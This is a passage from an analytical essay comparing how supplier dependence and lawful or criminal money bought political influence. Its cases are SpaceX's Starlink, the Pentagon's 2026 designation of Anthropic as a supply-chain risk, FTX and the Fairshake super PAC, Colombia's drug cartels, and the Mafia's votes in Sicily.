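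SpaceX also used the dependence to ask for money. CNN reported in October 2022 that the company had told the Pentagon it could not keep funding Starlink service for Ukraine, and that the next year would cost almost $400 million. Musk soon said he would keep paying, but in June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying the service. Musk and SpaceX did not need a lobbyist to get officials' attention, because the war effort would have suffered if officials had ignored him.

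Dependence also gives customers a reason to look elsewhere. In March 2025 Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off, but added that he would never do so. Poland, which paid for many of the terminals, warned that it might have to find another supplier. European governments discussed alternatives, though none could match Starlink's coverage at the time.

### Musk's election spending and his quarrel with Trump

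Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections, mostly through a super PAC that supported Donald Trump. The law barred SpaceX from giving the money itself because it is a federal contractor, but its shareholders could spend their own money. After the election Trump put Musk in charge of an effort to cut government spending, which gave him access to agencies that regulated his companies or bought from them.

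Musk's money was less effective with voters elsewhere. In spring 2025, he and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and their candidate lost by about ten points.

Musk and Trump fell out soon afterwards. At the end of May 2025 Trump withdrew his nomination of Jared Isaacman, a customer and ally of SpaceX, to run NASA. Musk attacked Trump's budget bill as wasteful. On 5 June Trump suggested that the government could save billions by ending Musk's subsidies and contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would begin to decommission Dragon, the capsule that carries NASA's astronauts, but took the threat back within hours.

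The administration did review the contracts. That July, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had concluded they could not cancel most of them, because the Defense Department and NASA needed the work. Musk's donations had not saved Isaacman's nomination or stopped the budget bill that Trump signed on 4 July, which ended a tax credit for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. The contracts survived, and the simplest explanation is that the government had no adequate substitute for SpaceX.

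SpaceX needed the government too, which may be why Musk's threat was short-lived. NASA was a major customer, and the company could not launch without federal licences. In October 2025 NASA's acting head said he would open SpaceX's Moon lander contract to competitors because the company had fallen behind schedule.

By then Musk and Trump were on better terms. Trump nominated Isaacman again in November, and Musk returned to funding Republicans. Bloomberg reports that he spent more than $445 million on the 2026 elections. The money may buy goodwill that protects him in another quarrel, but the events of 2025 give little reason to expect this, since $290 million had not prevented the first quarrel.

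### A supplier the Pentagon expected to replace

The Defense Department treated Anthropic, another technology supplier, very differently in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the department awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn the department told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

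On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met representatives of Anthropic. He praised Claude's capabilities but said that the department had many other vendors, none of whom had raised such concerns. He said that unless Anthropic agreed within three days, he would label it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Using the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential, even though the label implied that the military could do without it.

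Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving some six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Within hours, its competitor OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. One of Anthropic's partners switched to another company's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Anthropic feared the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they stood.

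A government can easily hurt a lawful business in this way, because the business has known customers who want to keep their own government contracts. But a lawful business can also sue. Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also wrote that the department was free to choose its AI vendor, so it could still replace Anthropic.

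Anthropic had to bring a separate case in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the department had also acted under a second law. In April that court refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the harm to Anthropic, which it called a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, against interference with the military's AI supply during a war.

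On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the department had reason to fear Anthropic might design Claude to block tasks the military considered authorised. They said the law applied to the company's conduct, whatever its motives, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The ruling covers only Defense Department work. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

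In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive.

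How easily the government could replace each company seems to explain only part of why SpaceX kept its contracts and Anthropic lost its own. Trump's quarrel with Musk was personal and political, while Anthropic wanted to keep limits on how the military used its product. Musk had also been Trump's largest donor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly told employees that the department disfavoured the company partly because it had not supported Trump. However, Lin's finding of retaliation rested on Anthropic's public statements, not on any failure to donate.

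The department also has a reasonable case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that a military cannot plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Musk's decision about Sevastopol is a good example of the problem, although it affected Ukraine's forces, not America's.

The department was not entirely sure it could do without Anthropic either. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries e-mailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with advanced cybersecurity abilities, and officials from several agencies discussed using it. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy it. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic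 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials pointed to the Pentagon's interest in Mythos when they urged the appeals court to reconsider.

SpaceX took more than a decade to become so hard to replace, and its competitors need years to build and test a rocket. An AI company can gain the same kind of hold over a government within months by releasing a better model, but it can lose that hold just as quickly when a competitor releases one that is as good.

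## FTX and Fairshake: stolen and lawful money spent on similar aims

Governments listened to the East India Company and SpaceX partly because they needed what those companies supplied. No government has a similar need for a cryptocurrency exchange, so the cryptocurrency industry has had to rely more on money. Two of the industry's political donors allow a rare comparison of stolen and lawful wealth. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, spent stolen money on the 2022 US elections. Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by cryptocurrency companies and their investors, spent heavily on the 2024 and 2026 elections.

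FTX and Fairshake both wanted Congress to write federal rules for the crypto industry. They also wanted the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to do more of the regulating and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees stocks and bonds, to do less. The CFTC is far smaller. According to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), critics think the industry prefers the CFTC because it would watch companies less closely, which industry executives deny.

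### How customers' deposits became donations

Sam Bankman-Fried founded a trading firm, Alameda Research, in 2017 and FTX in 2019. By early 2022 FTX claimed to handle about $15 billion of trades a day. The *Superseding Indictment*, filed by federal prosecutors in the Southern District of New York in February 2023, describes how Alameda got FTX customers' money. At first FTX had no bank account for customer deposits, so it told customers to wire their dollars to Alameda's accounts. A California bank refused to open an account for deposits unless FTX registered with the authorities and passed extra checks. Bankman-Fried then set up North Dimension, a company with no employees, and told the bank that the company needed an account for trading. The bank approved the account in April 2021, and FTX began sending customers' dollars there.

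Alameda's staff credited each deposit to the customer on an internal ledger, but Alameda controlled the dollars and could spend them. Bankman-Fried also had FTX's software altered so that Alameda could owe the exchange billions. The same software automatically closed out other customers' positions when their debts exceeded their collateral.

For many of the political donations, Alameda sent money to an FTX executive's personal bank account, and the executive quickly passed it to a campaign. Alameda's books recorded the transfers as loans or expenses, although the supposed loans had no written terms, interest or collateral. An internal spreadsheet listed more than $100 million in political contributions, while the FEC's public records showed none from Alameda.

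Bankman-Fried gave some of the money in his own name and became one of the largest publicly reported donors of the 2022 elections. He made other gifts through two straw donors, one for each party. Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering, gave to Democrats and left-leaning causes. His gifts included $1.1 million to the LGBTQ Victory Fund's federal PAC, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sam Bankman-Fried prosecutors allege plot to shape crypto policy* (2023). Singh was uncomfortable making such a gift in his name, but a consultant had told him he was the "center left face of our spending".

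Ryan Salame, who helped run FTX's Bahamian affiliate, gave more than $24 million, mostly to Republicans, according to West Hawaii Today's *Top FTX executive sentenced to 7 1/2 years in prison* (2024). Gizmodo reports that Bankman-Fried later said he hid his Republican donations because reporters would have been outraged, not because of regulators. But straw donors also let him give more to a candidate than the law allowed, which prosecutors say he did dozens of times.

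Roll Call (2023) reports that Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives made more than $71 million in political contributions in the two years before the 2022 midterms. In August 2023 prosecutors raised the figure to over $100 million, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Sam Bankman-Fried Charged with Using $100 Million in Stolen Funds*. Gifts to groups that don't disclose their donors might explain the difference.

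Bankman-Fried's straw donations to candidates failed all three tests for clean political money. The money came from stolen customer deposits, companies may not give to federal candidates, and the gifts were made in other people's names. If deposits also paid for his open gifts to super PACs, those gifts failed only the first test, and nobody could have learned that from the public record.

### What FTX got before anyone knew

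Bankman-Fried testified to the House Financial Services Committee in December 2021 and to the Senate Agriculture Committee in February 2022. He told the senators that, as a general principle, FTX kept customers' assets separate from its own. Customers' dollars were in fact going to an account that Alameda controlled. Access therefore let him reassure the people who might have investigated him, as well as argue for rules he liked.

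Bankman-Fried and his staff also met officials privately. The CFTC's chairman, Rostin Behnam, later told senators that he and his team had met with them ten times in fourteen months. FTX had asked the agency to let its US derivatives business settle trades made with borrowed money directly with customers, without brokers. White House visitor logs show that Bankman-Fried met one of President Biden's senior advisers in the spring of 2022.

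In August 2022 the two senators who led the Agriculture Committee, Debbie Stabenow and John Boozman, introduced the Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act. It would have given the CFTC authority over ordinary trading in bitcoin and similar assets. Bankman-Fried supported it publicly.

It is hard to say how much of this access came from donations. Prosecutors alleged that he gave money to improve his standing in Washington and to win over candidates who could help pass favourable laws, but they didn't need to show that the donations worked. An executive of Coinbase, a rival exchange, testified at the same House hearing, and any company with an application before the CFTC could expect some meetings. Vice attributes his influence partly to his donations and partly to his image as a humble man who planned to give away his billions. FTX also spent millions on celebrity advertisements, including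 one during the Super Bowl that called its US exchange "the most trusted way to buy and sell" digital assets. Stolen money paid for much of FTX's apparent success, so it probably helped him gain access even where no donation was involved.

In early 2021 Chinese authorities froze Alameda accounts containing about $1 billion, and lawyers lobbied for months to free them without success. Prosecutors alleged in an indictment that Bankman-Fried then approved a bribe of about $40 million to one or more Chinese officials, and that the accounts were unfrozen around the time of the payment. The jury that later convicted him did not consider this charge. If the allegation is true, one illegal payment achieved more, and more quickly, than all his American donations, because a few officials could unfreeze an account, while a new law needed majorities in both chambers of Congress.

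### The collapse in November 2022

On 2 November 2022 a news site published what appeared to be Alameda's balance sheet, which showed that much of the firm's wealth was a digital token FTX had created. Four days later the head of a rival exchange announced he would sell about $2.1 billion of the token. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, but FTX no longer had it.

Around this time Singh wrote to Bankman-Fried that he was worried about the "maybe 80m" of donations and other payments that had gone through his bank account. He proposed a backdated sale of cryptocurrency to erase the debt, but FTX collapsed first. It suspended withdrawals on about 8 November, the day of the midterm elections, and filed for bankruptcy that week.

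Bankman-Fried's donations had already helped candidates win, but he lost his money and reputation before the new Congress met. Customers exposed the theft, which nobody in Washington had uncovered, by asking for their money back.

Prosecutors indicted Sam Bankman-Fried within about a month of FTX's collapse. In 2023 a jury found him guilty of seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and Judge Lewis Kaplan later sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion, according to the Justice Department's *Samuel Bankman-Fried Sentenced to 25 Years*. None of the seven counts was for breaking campaign finance law. Prosecutors had dropped that charge because of the terms of his extradition from the Bahamas. They put the allegations back into a new indictment in August 2023, according to Blockworks' *New indictment alleges Sam Bankman-Fried gave more than $100M to politicians*.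 Fortune (2024) reports that they had left the campaign finance violations for a second trial, which never took place.

The evidence about the donations is nonetheless strong. Singh admitted his part when he testified at the trial. Salame pleaded guilty to conspiring to make unlawful contributions and to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business, and was sentenced to 90 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former FTX Executive Ryan Salame Sentenced To 90 Months In Prison*. In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction and wrote that he had spent customers' money on political contributions, among other things, according to Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). He applied for a presidential pardon the same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud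 conviction in FTX case* (2026).

FTX's new managers asked candidates, committees and charities to return what FTX's executives had given them. Three Democratic campaign organisations promised to return a combined total of more than $1 million, a small part of what the executives had given. Even recipients who repaid everything had been able to use the money before the election.

FTX withdrew its application to the CFTC. The Stabenow-Boozman bill expired with the old Congress in January 2023, without a committee vote. However, the bill's main idea, a larger role for the CFTC, still had support after Bankman-Fried lost his influence, because other companies wanted the same thing and had money of their own.

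### Fairshake's donors and methods

Fairshake began raising money in 2023. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ripple und die Krypto-Lobby nehmen Einfluss auf die US-Vorwahlen*, it had more than $193 million for the 2026 elections, including $56 million from Coinbase, $48 million from the payments company Ripple and $24 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. These three are its main donors.

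Super PACs may accept unlimited corporate money, so these companies did not need straw donors. Fairshake supports both parties through affiliated super PACs, with Defend American Jobs spending on Republicans and Protect Progress on Democrats. Salame and Singh divided their donations between the parties in a similar way, but Fairshake's arrangement is legal and its donors are publicly disclosed.

It was disputed whether all of the donors' wealth was lawful. The SEC had sued Ripple and Coinbase for breaking securities law, and in 2023 a judge found that some of Ripple's sales had done so. Under President Trump the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase. Coinbase's legal standing improved because the government changed its position, whereas Purdue's fortune had looked lawful until prosecutors learned more about the company.

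Sledge (2026) explains in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Fairshake builds up a very large fund, punishes candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and supports actual or potential allies in both parties, a method that some AI companies have copied. BTC-ECHO points out that Fairshake does not need to win every race, as long as politicians know that a vote against the industry could bring an opponent millions of dollars.

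In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent about $130 million, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. The table lists some of the industry's main targets in 2024 and 2026.

| Race | Crypto industry's spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| California Senate primary, 2024 | About $10 million against Katie Porter | Porter lost |
| Arizona Senate, 2024 | About $10 million for Ruben Gallego | Gallego won |
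| Ohio Senate, 2024 | About $40 million to help Bernie Moreno beat Sherrod Brown | Brown lost |
| Detroit House primary, 2026 | $2 million for Shri Thanedar | Thanedar lost |
| Nebraska Senate, 2026 | $14.1 million for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Ohio Senate, 2026 | $64 million against Sherrod Brown | Brown won |

The figures for Ohio and Nebraska come from CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. Crypto Valley Journal's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto lobby to rethink* gives $12 million for Fairshake's 2024 spending in Ohio, but most accounts use the higher figure.

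Wins like these are weak evidence of influence on their own, because some of the money goes to existing allies. Suzan DelBene, a Democrat from Washington state, was an original cosponsor of a May 2026 bill on cryptocurrency taxes. Protect Progress then spent about $100,000 supporting her in that year's primary, which she won.

Brown's two elections are more informative because the industry opposed the same man in the same state both times. He had chaired the Senate Banking Committee and often criticised cryptocurrency. In 2024 he lost by 3.8 percentage points, but Trump carried Ohio by about eleven, so Brown ran well ahead of his party's presidential candidate and might have lost even without the industry's advertising. In 2026 the industry spent $24 million more against him than in 2024, and he won by about four points while Democrats gained seats across the country. The political climate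 seems to have mattered more than the money.

Some influence may have lasted beyond Brown's defeat. During his 2026 campaign he told the New York Times that cryptocurrency had a role in the economy, a softer position than he had taken before, though he also promised to take on the "crypto/data center crowd".

### The GENIUS Act

The industry's main legislative success is the GENIUS Act of 2025, which covers stablecoins. These are cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to keep them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. The act sets standards for issuers and a procedure for licensing them (ABA Banking Journal, *Stablecoin legislation hits roadblock in Senate*, 2025). Companies wanted such a law because it would make stablecoins a recognised financial product that banks and shops could use with less legal risk.

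The bill first failed in the Senate on 8 May 2025, when it needed 60 votes to advance and got 48, with 49 against. Democrats who had earlier supported it withheld their support because they wanted stronger consumer protections, limits on stablecoins from large technology companies, and a ban on officials profiting from stablecoin businesses. Trump's family was already involved in one such business, World Liberty Financial.

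Dayen (2025), a critic of the industry, predicted on the same day in *Crypto Bill Fails for Now, but Democratic Deal Remains Intact* that Democrats would soon agree. He expected them to get a vote on an amendment against presidential profits, which the Republican majority would defeat, and then supply the votes to pass the bill. The bill did pass the Senate in June, by 68 votes to 30, and Trump signed it on 18 July.

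Ruben Gallego was one of the two Democrats negotiating the changes and the most senior Democrat on the subcommittee for digital assets. Fairshake had spent about $10 million to help elect him. On the day of the failed vote, he asked for a delay until the following Monday and told Republicans that enough Democrats wanted a bill to pass. This is what a donor would hope for, but he may have been sympathetic already, in which case Fairshake's spending mattered because it helped put him in the Senate.

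### The bill that money could not pass

The industry's larger goal is a law for the whole cryptocurrency market. The Clarity Act would divide oversight between the SEC and the CFTC and give the CFTC the larger share. Bankman-Fried's favoured bill had also sought to strengthen the CFTC. The House passed the Clarity Act by 294 votes to 134 in July 2025, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027*. It failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026 by 49 votes to 50, again short of the 60 it needed. All the Democrats who voted opposed it, as did four Republicans.

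Fairshake's money could not remove two obstacles. One was Trump's own profits from the industry, which weakened its position in 2026 after his support had made it much stronger in 2025. He disclosed that he and his family had earned $1.4 billion from cryptocurrency in 2025, and Democrats doubted that the bill's ethics clause would restrain him, partly because his own Justice Department would enforce it. Republicans offered tighter language the weekend before the vote, but it was not enough.

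The other obstacle was the banks. The bill would have let companies pay interest to stablecoin customers, and community bankers feared this would draw deposits out of local banks. Banks also have lawful wealth, long relationships with legislators and branches in every state. As Kang found in the energy industry, lobbying on one side partly cancels lobbying on the other.

The industry has gained favourable regulation despite its defeat in Congress. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, is a former adviser to the industry. His agency has proposed a set of rules for offering cryptocurrency assets to investors, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Fails to Advance CLARITY Act*, and both the SEC and the CFTC have issued exemptions. The industry still wants a law because a later administration could reverse rules like these more easily.

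Fairshake spent $166 million on the 2026 midterms, more than any other federal super PAC with corporate backing, according to NDTV Profit. Democrats nevertheless won both chambers. Brown's return to the Senate is awkward for the crypto industry because he may now help write its rules. Analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen think the Clarity Act is unlikely to progress in the next two years, and they expect Democrats to investigate World Liberty Financial.

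The industry still has supporters on the winning side. On 1 December 2026 two House Democrats, Steven Horsford and Josh Gottheimer, said a new version of the Clarity Act could pass in 2027 with stronger ethics rules, according to The Block's *Democrats Horsford and Gottheimer see a path to reviving the Clarity Act* (2026). Stand With Crypto, an industry lobby group, counts 226 members of the new House, a majority, as friendly by its own definition.

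### How far the comparison holds

Fairshake has a law, sympathetic regulators and supporters in both parties after more than three years of work. FTX had hearings, meetings and a bill for about a year, then lost them all within days. Several differences besides the lawfulness of the money could explain why Fairshake gained more.

Fairshake's total for two elections is about $296 million, roughly three times the highest estimate for FTX. The gap is smaller for Fairshake's first election alone, when it spent about $130 million, compared with $71 million to $100 million for FTX. Like FTX, Fairshake had not won a law by the end of its first election. The GENIUS Act became law eight months later, and FTX did not last that long after its own election.

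Politics had also changed. In 2023 and 2024, an honest FTX would have faced a divided Congress and an SEC determined to police the industry. Lawful cryptocurrency companies got no major law passed in those years. The House passed a bill on the cryptocurrency market in May 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. Trump's election was probably the biggest change in the industry's favour. Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race, although the founders of Andreessen Horowitz personally supported Trump.

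FTX also went bankrupt, and an honest exchange that did so would likewise have stopped giving money and soon lost its invitations to Washington. But its founder would probably have stayed out of prison, and politicians would have had less reason to rush to return his gifts. The theft contributed to the bankruptcy, because FTX could not survive a rush of withdrawals after Bankman-Fried had spent the deposits. Someone who steals from strangers and disappears does not face this danger, since his victims have no accounts with him to withdraw from. FTX is therefore a better guide to fraud inside a business than to theft in general.

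Using straw donors added a separate risk, since Salame's gifts would have been illegal even if Alameda had earned all the money honestly. The names of Fairshake's donors are already public, so critics can attack them but have no hidden names to expose.

Despite these differences, the FTX case is strong evidence about the early stage of influence. Legislators, regulators and White House staff treated Bankman-Fried much as they would have treated any rich businessman. In the prosecutors' account, the California bank asked the hardest questions about FTX's finances before the collapse, and wanted registration and extra checks before it would hold customers' deposits. FTX satisfied the bank with a false application.

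## Colombia's drug cartels: what criminal wealth bought in politics

Colombia's cocaine traffickers kept their political influence for years after ministers, newspapers and American diplomats had identified them as criminals, whereas Bankman-Fried lost his within days of people learning that he had spent stolen money. The traffickers helped finance presidential campaigns, bribed legislators and in 1991 got a clause they badly wanted into the national constitution. Their record is the strongest evidence that dirty money can buy political influence.

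### Pablo Escobar in Congress

Pablo Escobar, who led the cocaine traffickers of Medellín, learned about politics from a smuggler. According to *Colombia* (Rubio, 2016), Escobar worked as a young man for Alfredo Gómez, a contraband dealer who backed several congressional candidates in 1974, some of whom won. That year police arrested Escobar for stealing a vehicle. Gómez was in the same prison, and Escobar noticed that nationally known politicians visited Gómez there.

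After his release Escobar spent heavily on Medellín's poor. He funded nearly a hundred neighbourhood committees and planned to replace the city's slums with 5,000 new homes. The magazine *Semana* called him a Robin Hood. The Sacklers' gifts to museums had bought them public standing, but Escobar's gifts went to people who could also vote for him.

In 1982 Escobar ran for the House of Representatives as the alternate to Jairo Ortega, a former lawyer of Gómez's. An alternate could take the seat when its holder was absent. The two first tried to join New Liberalism, a party that campaigned against corruption, but its leader, Luis Carlos Galán, publicly rejected them at a rally in Medellín. A faction of the larger Liberal Party under Alberto Santofimio took them in. Ortega won, and the two took turns in the seat. Escobar now had immunity from prosecution, and the Spanish Socialist Party invited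 him to Madrid for the new prime minister's inauguration.

Public office also drew attention to Escobar. The new justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla, was an ally of Galán and pursued the traffickers. Ortega and Escobar tried to discredit him by showing Congress a copy of a trafficker's cheque to his party's campaign, but Lara Bonilla pursued them harder. In 1983 he got Escobar's immunity lifted so that an old murder case could reopen, and Escobar announced that he was leaving politics. On 30 April 1984 gunmen killed Lara Bonilla.

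The source of Escobar's money doesn't fully explain his fall, because a murder case would also have ended the political career of a man who had made his fortune lawfully. But such a man would have been less likely to have one in his past.

### The campaign against extradition

The traffickers most feared extradition to the United States, whose judges they could neither bribe nor frighten. At first they relied mainly on money to prevent it. According to Rubio, both main parties' presidential campaigns accepted traffickers' money in 1982. The Liberals took it through a car raffle, for which traffickers agreed to buy $350,000 worth of tickets, though one trafficker later put the true figure at about $800,000. The Conservative candidate, Belisario Betancur, had Escobar's cousin on his elections committee and publicly promised not to extradite Colombians. He won, but after Lara Bonilla's murder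 he announced he would revive extradition.

Escobar considered this a betrayal. Neither he nor a lawful donor could sue over a broken promise, but a lawful donor can openly support somebody else at the next election.

In mid-1984 the traffickers met a former president and Colombia's attorney general in Panama and offered to leave the cocaine business and invest their money in Colombia if the government gave up extradition. The talks failed, and Santofimio told Escobar that threats would work better than bribes. Over the next few years the traffickers blew up an airliner and murdered judges, journalists and politicians, including Galán, who was running for president in 1989.

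Bribery continued. Marulanda (2004), in *The 1991 Constitutional Assembly*, recalls that weeks after Galán's murder, the House of Representatives let traffickers influence the text of a constitutional reform. The Senate abandoned the whole reform rather than accept that text. As in the Washington cases that Baumgartner's team studied, blocking a change was easier than passing one.

In 1991 an elected assembly of 74 people wrote a new constitution, so the traffickers had a single body to win over. The Medellín cartel and its rival in Cali made a truce in their war and divided the work. Cali paid for campaigns and bribed delegates, while Medellín kidnapped people. Marulanda, a delegate, writes that many of his colleagues received messages threatening to kill them if extradition remained legal, and that traffickers held seven prominent Colombians hostage. The assembly banned the extradition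 of Colombian citizens. Escobar surrendered the same day and went to a prison built to his specifications.

Lawful businesses were lobbying the same assembly. They kept advisers in the building's public rooms, who gave sympathetic delegates studies and arguments to use in debate. The largest groups had helped to pay for election campaigns, owned newspapers and broadcasters, and worked through the government. Marulanda believes that they got their way on economic policy and media regulation. He is only one delegate, and he disliked their influence, but by his account both lawful and criminal wealth succeeded in the assembly. The companies could send people to argue their case in person, whereas the traffickers used kidnapping to get a hearing.

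The ban on extradition lasted six years. Under pressure from the United States, Congress amended the constitution in 1997 to allow extradition for crimes committed after the change. By then Escobar was dead and the leaders of the Cali cartel were in prison, so legislators had less to fear than the delegates who banned extradition in 1991. By 2016 Colombia had extradited more than 1,000 people, according to *What do you mean Colombia's extradition treaty with the US was never* (Alsema, 2016).

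Lawful companies can also lose political influence, but Rubio's example of one suggests that this can happen without a war. Bavaria, a Colombian brewer that had a large team of lobbyists and paid important members of Congress, blocked higher beer taxes for decades. That became harder only when a multinational bought the company and had to follow international rules against such payments.

### Ernesto Samper's campaign and Proceso 8000

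Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela, the brothers who led the Cali cartel, behaved more like businessmen than Escobar did. They owned a drugstore chain that came to handle about half of Colombia's pharmaceutical market. They used it to launder their money, and its low prices made them look like friends of the poor. They distrusted politicians and kept two lists of them, one of proven friends and one of people they considered unreliable but necessary. A prosecutor explained that the brothers bought as many influential congressmen as they could because any of them might later change sides.

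After Escobar's death in 1993, the brothers wanted to surrender in return for mild sentences and a guarantee against extradition. Ernesto Samper ran for president as a Liberal in 1994. His campaign treasurer, Santiago Medina, later described a meeting in Madrid, where Samper was ambassador, at which Samper agreed to support such a deal. The brothers sent money and got a signed list of planned expenses as a receipt.

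Accounts of the amount differ. Panamá América's *Ernesto Samper niega soborno de cartel de Cali* reports an alleged $5 million, while Colombia Reports cites court testimony by Miguel's son that the cartel gave $10 million. Rubio writes that a coalition of traffickers raised $15 million. Some money went directly to local politicians, which may explain part of the difference.

Samper won, and barely 48 hours later tapes surfaced of what seemed to be the brothers discussing the payments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Money Allegation Dogs Colombia's President-Elect*. The investigation became known as Proceso 8000, after its file number. Fernando Botero, Samper's campaign manager and later his defence minister, went to prison, and courts convicted several of Samper's allies in Congress.

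Only Congress could put President Samper on trial, and on 12 June 1996 the House voted to clear him. Reuters' *Colombia* (1996) notes that his own party dominated the 165-member chamber. Two years later he admitted to Congress that drug money had entered his campaign, but said he had not known at the time. The Los Angeles Times' *Samper Presidency Ends, but Funds Scandal Far From Over* reports that a citizens' committee had accused the government of rewarding the members who cleared him with unusually generous public works in their districts. Governments often favour their supporters' districts, however, so the spending alone does not prove that the votes were bought.

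The United States punished Colombia in 1996 and 1997 by formally declaring that it was not cooperating against drugs, which put aid and loans at risk. It also revoked Samper's visa, though it never charged him with a crime, according to Colombia Reports. *Best way to combat corruption is to give a good example* (Alsema, 2018) reports that in 2018 he was still the only former Colombian president the United States would not admit.

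The Cali cartel got little for its money. Police arrested both brothers in 1995, within a year of Samper taking office. The scandal may even have hurt them, since Samper was suspected of working for the cartel and had to show that he was not. Congress restored extradition through a 1997 amendment, while he was still president, and Colombia sent the brothers to the United States in 2004 and 2005 on charges that covered trafficking after the amendment.

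### How a threat lowers the price of a bribe

Colombians called the traffickers' offer to officials *plata o plomo*, silver or lead, meaning a bribe or a bullet. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) models this offer. An official who makes a corrupt deal suffers some harm, such as a bad conscience or the risk of prison. He accepts if the bribe is at least as large as that harm minus the harm he would suffer for refusing.

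Suppose a judge would need $100,000 to make up for the guilt and risk of freeing a trafficker. A cartel that only bribes must pay him the full amount. If it also threatens him with harm he would pay $70,000 to avoid, a bribe of $30,000 is enough. He is then $70,000 worse off whether he accepts or refuses, whereas bribery alone would have left him no worse off.

Some officials will refuse any offer, and the cartel has to carry out its threats against them to remain credible. Suppose four judges in five can be bought, and punishing the fifth costs the cartel $20,000. If threats lower the bribe from $100,000 to $30,000, the cartel's average spending per judge falls from $80,000 to $28,000 (0.8 × $30,000 + 0.2 × $20,000). Since only four judges in five grant the favour, it must be worth at least $35,000 to the cartel, down from $100,000 without threats, so more groups find it profitable to corrupt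 officials. The model also predicts that capable people will avoid public office, because threats make the job less attractive.

The model helps to explain why political favours can be cheap, which was Tullock's puzzle about American campaign money. Dal Bó and colleagues count lawsuits, smear campaigns and negative advertising as threats, as well as violence, so Fairshake's readiness to spend millions against a hostile candidate is a threat in their sense. Pulejo and Querubín (2023), in *Plata y Plomo*, found evidence that criminals treat bribes and violence as substitutes. Better-paid politicians were more likely to prevent corruption in public procurement, and criminals responded with more violence against them.

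The model leaves out backlash and blackmail, which both mattered in Colombia. Lara Bonilla's murder turned Betancur against the traffickers he had promised not to extradite. In 1996, a congressman sponsored a debate on whether the imprisoned Rodríguez brothers had influenced a vote on a law about confiscating criminals' property. The brothers sent him a copy of his own letter thanking a trafficker for financing his campaign. Criminal money therefore has one advantage over lawful money if the donor is willing to ruin the recipient. A lawful donation gives the donor no such hold over a politician because it is usually public already.

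### The Mafia's votes in Sicily

Colombia's scandals show that criminals paid politicians, but not how many votes the criminals could deliver. *Mafia in the ballot box* (De Feo and De Luca, 2017) studies this in Sicily, using results from 370 municipalities in twelve elections to the lower house of Italy's parliament. A 1987 police report identified 80 of these municipalities as Mafia strongholds. Former Mafia members testified that the organization had supported the Christian Democrats, Italy's main governing party from 1946 to 1992.

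Mafia towns may differ from other towns in many ways, so De Feo and De Luca looked at how the vote changed when the Communists, the main opposition, gained ground in the rest of Italy. Seats in the lower house depended on national vote totals, so a vote won in Palermo could replace one lost in Milan. This made the Mafia's help more valuable to the Christian Democrats when the national race was close. If the Mafia was selling votes, the party should have gained in Mafia towns relative to other Sicilian towns at those times.

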